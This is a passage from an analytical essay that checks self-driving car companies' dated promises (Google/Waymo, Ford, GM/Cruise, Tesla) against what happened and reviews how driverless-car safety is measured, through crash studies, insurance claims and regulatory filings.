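AI researchers had dismissed neural networks before the public became disappointed in AI, so that disappointment doesn't explain all of the neglect. A leading 1983 textbook gave neural networks two sentences, which said that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had never succeeded and that the book would not discuss them further. No one can say how much sooner deep learning would have arrived with more money, since it needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1990. It is reasonable to conclude that disbelief in the whole field gave funders no way to distinguish a method that was reaching its limits from one that had hardly been tried.

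DARPA's autonomous vehicle is a clearer example of the same problem. The agency was right that the vehicle would not meet the promises made to Congress. But DARPA had also paid for research at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, which provided an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles. In 1987, the correct judgement that the vehicle would not be ready for the army soon may have sounded much the same as the mistaken judgement that research on self-driving vehicles was a waste of money.

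### Whether there was an earlier winter

Many histories of AI say that the field promised too much and lost funding in a first "AI winter" in the 1970s. They usually blame two official reports. In 1966 the ALPAC committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, told the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Funding for machine translation then fell sharply. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and most British universities lost support for AI research.

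Haigh argues that the first of these winters never happened. He accepts that AI faced prominent sceptics from the late 1960s, but describes the 1970s as years of steady growth for its researchers. Mentions of AI in print rose throughout the decade, and at least seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977. In 1968 the model curriculum of the main American computing society included one AI course, recommended only for master's students and a small group of undergraduates. Ten years later the society proposed an AI elective and wanted students in a core course to learn Lisp.

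The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. ALPAC dealt with translation, and Lighthill's report harmed AI research in Britain, while Haigh's evidence is largely American and measures the size of the whole field. A field can grow while particular groups lose their grants, as Peter Hart's robot project at SRI did. But the difference matters to anyone who cites "the AI winters" as a pattern, since even the later one may not have happened everywhere. Haigh notes that in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

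## Self-driving cars: promised dates and what happened

DARPA researched self-driving vehicles in the 1980s, and Google started a much better-funded self-driving car project in 2009. Within a few years, the heads of technology companies and car makers were promising self-driving cars by specific dates. Most of those dates have now passed, and checking the promises takes no technical expertise. Driverless taxis now exist, so we can tell which promises were met late and which have not been met at all.

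### Driver assistance and driverless service

In a car with driver assistance, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes responsibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works this way, despite its name. Companies developing driverless cars usually begin with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. In a driverless service, people pay for rides with no driver or safety monitor in the car, though staff elsewhere may help when the car gets stuck.

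SAE International, an engineering society, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Driver assistance like Tesla's is level 2. A level 4 car needs no human driver, but only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. A level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive. The grade depends on what the makers designed the car to do, so a company can truthfully call a prototype level 4 while a safety driver is still correcting its mistakes.

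A promise of a self-driving car can leave unclear whether it means level 4 or level 5. Suppose a company says that in five years it will have a car that drives itself. A man in Montana imagines sleeping on the way to a ski resort. Five years later the company opens a taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, where it has mapped every street, snow is very rare and a mechanic can reach any stranded car in half an hour. The taxis drive themselves, so the company says it has kept its promise, but the man in Montana still has to drive.

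In 2015 a reporter asked Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, when people would be able to buy one of the cars, and Fortune (2015) reported that he indicated about four years. Urmson said his goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driver's licence, which Californians can get at 16. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo has never sold a car to the public, and its taxis serve only certain cities, so teenagers elsewhere still have reason to get a licence.

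Ford's promise was narrow from the start. In a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford said it intended to have a "high-volume" level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021. The Drive's *Ford Says It Will Have Fully Self-Driving Cars by 2021* explained that the cars would run only in areas Ford had already mapped and approved, a limit the headline left out. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and that sales to consumers would come later. Someone who read only the headlines would have expected much more than Ford had promised for 2021.

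### Eleven promises

The table covers Google (later Waymo), Ford, General Motors and Tesla, which all promised a great deal and spent heavily. Each entry is a public statement by the company or one of its leaders, with a date and a result that an outsider could check. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the due date is the date of the statement plus that number.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
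|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | "You can count on one hand" the years until people can experience this | 2017 | Three years late: driverless rides for the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | September 2013 | "We should be able to do 90 percent of miles driven" autonomously | 2016 | Not met: Tesla owners still have to supervise |
| Chris Urmson, Google | October 2015 | A self-driving car to buy in about four years | 2019 | Not met |
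| Ford | August 2016 | A high-volume level 4 vehicle for ride sharing | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | A commercial driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | Two and a half years late: its subsidiary Cruise charged for driverless rides from June 2022, and has since closed |
| Waymo | Early 2018 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix | 2018 | Almost two years late: the service opened in December 2018 with safety drivers |
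| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Not met |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Not met |
| Waymo | December 2024 | Driverless rides for the public in Miami | 2026 | On time: January 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | January 2025 | Unsupervised driving "as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Seven months late: the service opened in June with safety monitors |
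| Elon Musk, Tesla | July 2025 | Autonomous taxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Not met |

One of the eleven promises came true on time, four came true late, and six have not come true. The four late ones took between seven months and three years longer than promised, with a median of about two years. That median excludes the six unfulfilled promises, some of which are more than five years overdue. If we count each of those six as late by the time that has passed so far, the median delay for all eleven is at least three years.

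These figures describe the eleven promises and are not a base rate for the industry. People remember and repeat the boldest promises, which are also the most likely to fail. A fairer sample would include the many routine announcements of a new suburb or airport route, which companies probably keep more often. The table includes Waymo's promise about Miami partly as an example of these. By the time Waymo made that promise, it had been running driverless taxis in Phoenix for four years. It therefore had a working service to copy and good information about how long it takes to open in a new city, both of which Google lacked in 2012.

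The score also depends on how generously one reads the promises. Brin, a Google co-founder, spoke at the signing of a California law that allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads. According to Mountain View Voice (2012), he said a broad group of Google employees would try the cars in the next year, and the public would get them "several years after that". He then made the remark about counting the years on one hand. At the same event, he also predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

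Brin was right if "experience this" means riding in the back while a Google employee sits at the wheel, since Waymo began giving members of the public such rides in Phoenix in 2017. Rides with nobody at the wheel came three years later than he forecast. His longer forecast, of a decade, came true two years before its deadline. Newspapers and critics have generally quoted the shortest of the three forecasts.

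Brin was also frank about how far Google still had to go. The software could not cope with construction zones and handed control back to the driver. A person had to step in for safety about once every 50,000 miles, which Brin said was not good enough. An ordinary American driver takes about four years to cover that distance, so a passenger trying the car for an afternoon would very probably have seen it drive without anyone having to step in. But a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would get into about 1,000 dangerous situations a year, or nearly three a day, with nobody there to take over. The limits Brin described gave his audience reason to doubt his date, but not to doubt that the car could drive.

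### Musk's forecasts since 2013

Musk has made far more dated forecasts about self-driving than anyone else in the industry. Press reports, interviews and recordings of investor calls contain at least 37 of his forecasts about Tesla's cars, made between September 2013 and January 2026. Of these, 28 failed, four came partly true, two came true and three are due at the end of 2026.

Both successes were modest, and Musk predicted them only shortly beforehand. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home, as he had said it would that month. In January 2026 he expected Tesla to start building the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in April. Tesla did so, though very slowly. But his short-range predictions could also fail. In February 2018 he thought a Tesla could drive itself from coast to coast within three months, or six "at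 the outside", but none did so in that time.

Many of the 28 failures repeat one forecast with a new date, so they are not independent mistakes. In 2015 Musk expected full autonomy in two or three years. By late 2018 he expected it the next year, and from 2019 to 2023 he said almost every year that it would come by December. His dates were much nearer than those of the other forecasters of machine intelligence, who kept their goal about twenty years away.

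Elon Musk understood how reliable self-driving software had to be, but badly misjudged how long it would take to reach that level. In 2017 he explained that a car that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would still crash too often for anyone to sleep in it. In the same answer, he predicted that people would be able to sleep in a Tesla in about two years.

Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was less absurd than it sounds now, because it relied on cars Tesla was already selling rather than on building a million taxis in a year. He said the cars already had all the equipment they needed, and new software would turn them into taxis that earned money while their owners slept. He allowed that regulators would not approve them everywhere. If the software had been ready, there would have been roughly enough cars. But the whole forecast depended on the software, and when it wasn't ready, the result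 was zero robotaxis rather than a smaller fleet. Owners still cannot add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet. In July 2025 Musk said "confidently" that they would be able to in 2026, and in October 2026 Tesla moved this to 2027.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla carried its first paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with a small fleet and invited riders. An employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that stopped the car. In January, Musk had promised "unsupervised" driving. He met the date for opening a service, but the cars were still supervised.

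In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla's taxis would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year, "subject to regulatory approvals". At the end of the year, Tesla was operating in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car that carried the public. About 10 million people, or 3 per cent of the population, live in those two areas, and most of them would have had difficulty getting a ride.

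Tesla began removing the monitors from some Austin cars in January 2026. By July, customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its taxis, 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). An employee was therefore in the car for about 85 per cent of the distance. Musk had earlier contrasted Waymo's slow progress from city to city with Tesla's "general solution that works anywhere". A Tesla vice president was now telling analysts that regulations differed from one city to the next, which had also been true a year earlier.

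Tesla's managers spoke more cautiously on that occasion than before, and its shares fell almost 10 per cent, wiping out more than $140 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to the full quarterly results, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the change of tone. But BNN Bloomberg notes that investors had valued the company on the promise that taxis and robots would one day bring in most of its money. A chief executive in that position has a strong incentive to name an early date, whatever he believes.

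Tesla's unsupervised driving grew very fast after July. In September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the total at a million miles, and by October it was over 3.3 million. These totals may include empty cars on their way to a passenger, which the 380,000 paid miles leave out, so the growth may be slightly less steep than it looks. By late November Tesla was running cars without monitors in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, and Cybercabs were carrying the public in Austin and Dallas. In the Bay Area it still used safety drivers.

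On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included miles driven with a supervisor or during testing before the service opened. The total probably did include such miles, since the October figure for unsupervised driving was about a third as large. The same article puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars, citing a website that relies partly on reports by the public. That is about 0.13 per cent of the million cars Musk had promised for 2020.

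Musk also chose comparisons that flattered Tesla. For one week in October 2026, Tesla's taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, and he declared the contest over. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally. The Austin figure was correct, and impressive for a company that had started sixteen months earlier, but it did not support what Musk said about the industry.

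At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was 99 per cent confident that the company's unsupervised self-driving system would work "everywhere on Earth next year", according to Ehsan (2026) in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. A report by the news agency dpa, published as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Musk*, does not include the percentage. In that report, Musk said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work all over the world in 2027, but that people could use it only where regulators approved.

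The condition makes the forecast harder to check. If a country refuses permission, Musk can say that the software would have worked there, and nobody can test that claim through ordinary use. Tesla does have some experience abroad. By the third quarter of 2026, regulators in nine European Union countries had approved its driver assistance, and it had more than 100,000 customers there, all of whom must watch the road. But Cybercabs still run only inside areas that Tesla has marked out. Musk was much more careful when an investor asked about owning one minutes after the forecast. He said that Tesla had been slow to sell them because they have no controls, and that he expected the company to keep most of the fleet.

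Elon Musk's 99 per cent confidence also adds little to the forecast, because he has been about as wrong when certain as when he said "probably". In February 2019 he was "certain" that by the end of that year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a car park and drive all the way to the destination without anyone stepping in, and said it was "not a question mark". Two months later he said the million robotaxis were coming "for sure".

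### Waymo's long delay

Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes how a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin in the autumn of 2015. He had ridden in an earlier car in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, but this time he had neither. The company called this the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. Members of the public in Austin could not take such a ride until March 2025.

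Most of what Google's forecasters had left out happened in those nine years. One ride on a chosen route showed that the car could complete that trip once. To run a service, Waymo had to know that its cars would cope with fire engines, roadworks and drunk pedestrians at any hour. It also had to build depots, hire staff to clean the cars and get permission from regulators. In 2015 an observer who had seen Mahan's ride and believed everything Waymo said about it would have had good evidence of what the car could do, but almost none about when a service would start.

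Waymo opened the first commercial service, near Phoenix, in December 2018 to a few hundred people who had already been testing the cars. It had said that nobody would be at the wheel, but employees still sat there. In October 2020 it began offering the general public rides without safety drivers in the same suburbs.

Waymo's plans for its fleet were less accurate. In March 2018 it announced that Jaguar would build it up to 20,000 electric cars in the first two years of production, which began in 2020. Two months later it agreed on up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. The wording "up to" allowed Waymo to buy fewer, but newspapers put the large numbers in their headlines. In May 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 cars in service. The Jaguars alone were supposed to provide a million trips a day. In late 2026 Waymo was providing somewhat more than 500,000 rides a week, about a fourteenth of that rate.

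After a slow start, Waymo grew quickly. Kothari notes that the company needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one year for the next 10 million. By the end of March 2026 the total was over 220 million. By September 2026 Waymo had opened driverless service to the public in 14 American cities and was preparing for London, Munich and Tokyo.

Sceptics' predictions held up well from 2017 to about 2022. Each missed date seemed to confirm that the cars would not come, but Waymo's rapid growth after that would have surprised anyone who had learned to expect another delay. The 2015 *Fortune* article reported that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was at least a decade away. They were right about cars that people can buy, but paid driverless taxis arrived in half that time. For the service Waymo built, their forecast was therefore further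 off than Brin's.

### What Cruise left out

General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and told investors in 2017 that it would have a commercial service in 2019. In the summer of 2019, Cruise postponed the launch, saying it needed more testing. In 2021, General Motors told investors that Cruise might earn $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022 and started charging for them in June.

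On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software had misread the collision, and the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told journalists about the first part of the incident and showed them a video that ended before the dragging. The next day its employees met officials and tried to play the full video, but had trouble with the internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and said that employees had relied on the video to show what happened instead of explaining it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety agency.

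California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

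Whether this counts as hype or fraud depends on what Cruise's employees intended. Either way, after October 2023 people had good reason to distrust what Cruise said about safety, including its earlier statements. They still had no reason to think its cars had secretly had drivers, because thousands of San Franciscans had ridden in them and seen the empty driver's seat. People had reason to doubt only the claims for which Cruise's word was the main evidence, and the most important of these were about safety.

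General Motors' investors could have believed everything they were told about the crash and still been wrong to expect $50 billion from Cruise, because it had to pay for cars, repairs and a large staff from the fares of a small number of passengers. Ford had similar doubts about its own project. In 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving software, because it had decided that profitable autonomous vehicles at large scale were a long way off. It moved its money to driver assistance, which it could sell at once.

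### What courts and regulators decided about Tesla

American law treats false statements about a product on sale differently from failed forecasts, and Tesla has benefited from this. In February 2023 investors sued Musk and the company for securities fraud, alleging that they had misled shareholders about when self-driving would arrive and how well it worked. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in September 2024 but allowed the investors to refile. She accepted Tesla's argument that statements at issue were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

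The ruling does not mean that the forecasts were sound, because the defence rests on the claim that nobody should take such remarks seriously. That defence fits some of the forecasts badly, since "over a million robotaxis" by the end of "next year" gives both a number and a deadline. American securities law separately protects many forecasts when a company attaches suitable warnings, and Tesla had warned customers that full autonomy depended on billions of miles of experience and on regulators. A company can therefore announce a date publicly, put its doubts in the small print, and miss the date without owing its shareholders anything.

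From 2016, Tesla said its new cars had all the hardware they would need to drive themselves. In August 2025 a federal judge in California allowed many of the state's buyers of Tesla's self-driving software to sue over this claim as a group. She found their complaints similar enough for one case, but did not decide whether Tesla had misled them.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers by calling its driver assistance "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", when both needed a person watching the road. An administrative judge agreed after a hearing and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the "Full Self-Driving" name. It stopped using "Autopilot" in its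 California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences.

The regulator could settle the question about names without predicting anything, because it only needed to know what a buyer would understand by "Full Self-Driving" and whether the car on sale could do it. Tesla's claims about what its cars could already do were easier to test than Musk's claims about the next year, and the company had to change its behaviour only over the former.

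### Late, smaller or not at all

The five promises in the table that came true, on time or late, were all to start a driverless taxi service in a limited area. The six that have not come true involved large numbers, private cars, or driving almost everywhere. Brin, General Motors, Waymo in 2018 and Musk in Austin were wrong mainly about the date. Urmson and Musk in 2013 were also wrong about scope, since they expected ordinary owners to have technology that companies so far offer only in taxis. Ford gave up on its promise. Waymo's promise of 20,000 Jaguars and Musk's promises of a million robotaxis and a service covering half the population failed on both date and scale.

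Some of these promises may still come true. Tesla could reach half of the American population in a few years if it keeps growing as it did in the autumn of 2026. It would then have met Musk's goal later than he predicted, as often happens with his predictions. Ford will not keep its promise, because it is no longer building the vehicle.

A listener could have made more accurate forecasts than the companies by reducing each promise to taxis in one city and adding three years to the date. This crude rule would have worked well for Google and General Motors. It would still have been two years too early for Tesla's promise of a million robotaxis, and it would have wrongly predicted a Ford taxi service in 2024.

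## How the performance of driverless cars is measured

It is easy to check whether a driverless car service opened by its promised date. Waymo also claims that its cars are safer than human drivers in the places where they operate, and serious crashes are too rare for anyone to check that by taking a ride. To test the claim, a researcher needs the number of crashes and the number of miles driven, both for Waymo's cars and for people driving in similar places. The researcher must also choose which crashes to count, and that choice can greatly affect the result.

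### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. Write r for the true rate of deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

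e^(−rn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n miles with no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. A new driver who has gone 30,000 miles without a crash has therefore shown only that they probably crash less than once every 10,000 miles, which would still be a very high crash rate.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do better, a company would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before companies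 released them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher death rate for 2022, 1.34 per 100 million miles, which lowers the target to about 224 million miles.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no driver in the car up to the end of June 2026. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it must have passed the rule of three's target of 275 million in early July, but that target applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but a count of deaths per mile includes it regardless of fault. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the target rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. It has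 also driven most of its miles while running a public service, so this evidence came too late to help anyone decide whether to allow the service.

The calculation treats the miles as the only evidence about the car. A researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. The researcher argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that gave some confidence in it beforehand, and that safe miles should add to this prior confidence. The researcher admitted that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the confidence one starts with. This argument doesn't help a listener who doubts the company's precautions.

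Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can provide useful evidence about injuries after tens of millions of miles. Most published studies therefore concentrate on them.

### Disengagements and federal crash reports

Before there were driverless fleets, journalists often compared companies by their disengagements, the times when the safety driver took over or the software handed back control because of a failure or a danger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often these happened. Brin's figure of one intervention every 50,000 miles was a disengagement rate.

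The number of disengagements a company reports depends on where it tests and what it tells its drivers. A company that tests downtown at rush hour and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will report many more than one with identical software that tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait and see what the car does. Yet the company reporting more disengagements is probably testing more safely and learning more. Tesla reported hardly any test miles to the state because it classed its software as driver assistance, which the reporting rule did not cover. Once a company removes the safety driver, there is nobody in the car to disengage the software.

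Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The increase may reflect more driving rather than more dangerous cars. Waymo, which has the largest fleet, drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and about 120 million in 2025, so its mileage tripled while the industry's incidents less than doubled. Some of that difference may be because the agency stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in June 2025.

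The reports also need a lot of cleaning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), began with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these from the comparison, including incidents that happened in car parks or while a person was driving, and those in which the car only ran over debris or was struck by the arm of a parking gate. They judged that only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 were, or might have been, serious enough for an ordinary person to report to the police.

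*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) also shows that using towing as a sign of a serious crash makes self-driving cars look worse than they are. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. The self-driving car had usually been hit, often while standing still, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if only a sensor is damaged.

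The wording of the reports has the opposite effect. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and Jang had a language model classify crashes from them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party, but the model concluded this from the company's description in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to determine who hit whom. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars ran into someone else about once for every eight times someone ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company, but without mileage it can't show whether self-driving cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

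### Waymo compared with human drivers

Researchers need mileage to compare crash rates, and Waymo is the only large operator of driverless cars that publishes it in enough detail. Waymo's own researchers wrote its latest peer-reviewed crash study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers used police reports and state mileage records to compare Waymo's cars with people driving the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag went off (76 to 98 per cent). The researchers also found fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists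 and motorcyclists, and no statistically significant increase in any of eleven crash types.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles. IIHS, which insurance companies fund, used a different method. Three of its researchers read each crash description and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

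| Comparison | What counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Same | Crash in which any airbag went off | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Same | Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | Crash a person would report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
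| Same | Such a crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The 68 per cent reduction that IIHS found has a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and the 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes has an interval of 68 to 89 per cent. The study recorded no deaths involving a Waymo, but this is weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. Average human drivers in the same areas would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so they would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

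The two sets of injury rates differ by a factor of more than two, yet the reductions are almost identical. The methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. But both methods rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports, so if Waymo had misreported either, both results would be wrong in the same direction. A company would find it hard to hide many injury crashes, since other people are usually involved, and it would risk legal penalties, as Cruise's fine for a false report shows.

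In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in crashes depends a good deal on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes people never report and gives more weight to the busy neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate. The reduction in injury crashes is 90 per cent on Waymo's figures and 76 per cent on those from IIHS. For all crashes that a person would report, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes.

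One criticism of the injury figures is that many driverless cars are empty and so have no passenger to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes in his sample and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, since airbag crashes would not have fallen so far if empty cars were the main reason for the lower injury rate.

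Another criticism is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either average drivers or sober, attentive ones. The results support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than average human driving, but they don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

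Critics can also question Waymo's assumption that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, a federal estimate that may not suit every city. Dropping the assumption would reduce the difference in injury crashes from 82 to about 74 per cent, which is still large.

It is less clear how far the results apply elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo answers that it compares the cars with people driving in the same areas, which makes the comparison fairer but provides no evidence about other places. The cities in its data get little or no snow, and its published comparisons leave out freeways.

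### Insurance claims

Crash counts include every collision, regardless of who caused it. Claims against Waymo's liability insurance come closer to measuring fault, because the people who file them say a Waymo car damaged their property or hurt them.

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer property claims than human drivers and no injury claims. For the second, which covered 25.3 million miles, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of its advantage.

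Insurance claims are an imperfect measure of safety. Injured people may take months or years to file one, so the most recent miles can look safer than they were. People may also be quicker to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. Waymo took part in the research, so these studies are not fully independent.

### What Waymo had to report in California

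The California Public Utilities Commission regulates driverless taxi services and requires Waymo to file figures every quarter. Hubbard (2026) analysed the figures for July to September 2026 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides in California in September, 50 per cent more than a year before. This is very strong evidence that the company runs a large service, but the figure does not measure profit. September was also an unusually good month, and the total for the quarter, 4.08 million rides, was 3 per cent lower than in the previous quarter.

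Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in those three months, 47.9 per cent of them without a rider, up from 41.1 per cent. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the cars drove about 8.2 miles for each one. Empty miles cost money and add to traffic. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have had too many cars for a quiet summer, or may have been sending them into new areas, but the filing does not give a reason. Human taxi drivers also spend part of their day without a passenger, so the percentage alone doesn't show that Waymo is less efficient than they are.

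Waymo reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles. That is higher than the 4.06 crashes per million miles that IIHS found for human drivers, but it does not show that Waymo is more dangerous, because the commission counts any contact, however slight, while the human figure includes only crashes in police records. In its federal reports, Waymo estimates that 41 per cent of collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile an hour. A fairer comparison is with Waymo's previous quarter, which had 291 collisions in fewer miles, or about 10 per million. The improvement is too large to be chance, though some of it may come from the increase in empty driving, if the empty cars used quieter streets.

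Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 and began returning them at the end of July, more than two months later. Its rides in California fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 a week in September. Hubbard says the fall coincides with the pause but does not claim that the pause caused all of it. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include them in its safety comparisons, so those results, even if correct, did not measure how safe the cars were on freeways.

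### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

When it is unclear what a Waymo should do, its software can request advice from a person in a control centre, who looks at pictures from the car's cameras and answers while the software goes on steering and braking. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Waymo also uses an app to pay people around $20 to go and help a stuck car, for instance by closing a door that a passenger left open.

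In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 161,824 stops in California at which remote staff helped a car. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or roughly 73 an hour across the state. If each took five minutes, about six people working at any one time could handle the average load, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that remote workers are secretly driving the cars. But the figure counts only stops, so it may miss questions that staff answered while a car was still moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, which suggests that a larger fleet will need more remote staff unless the software improves.

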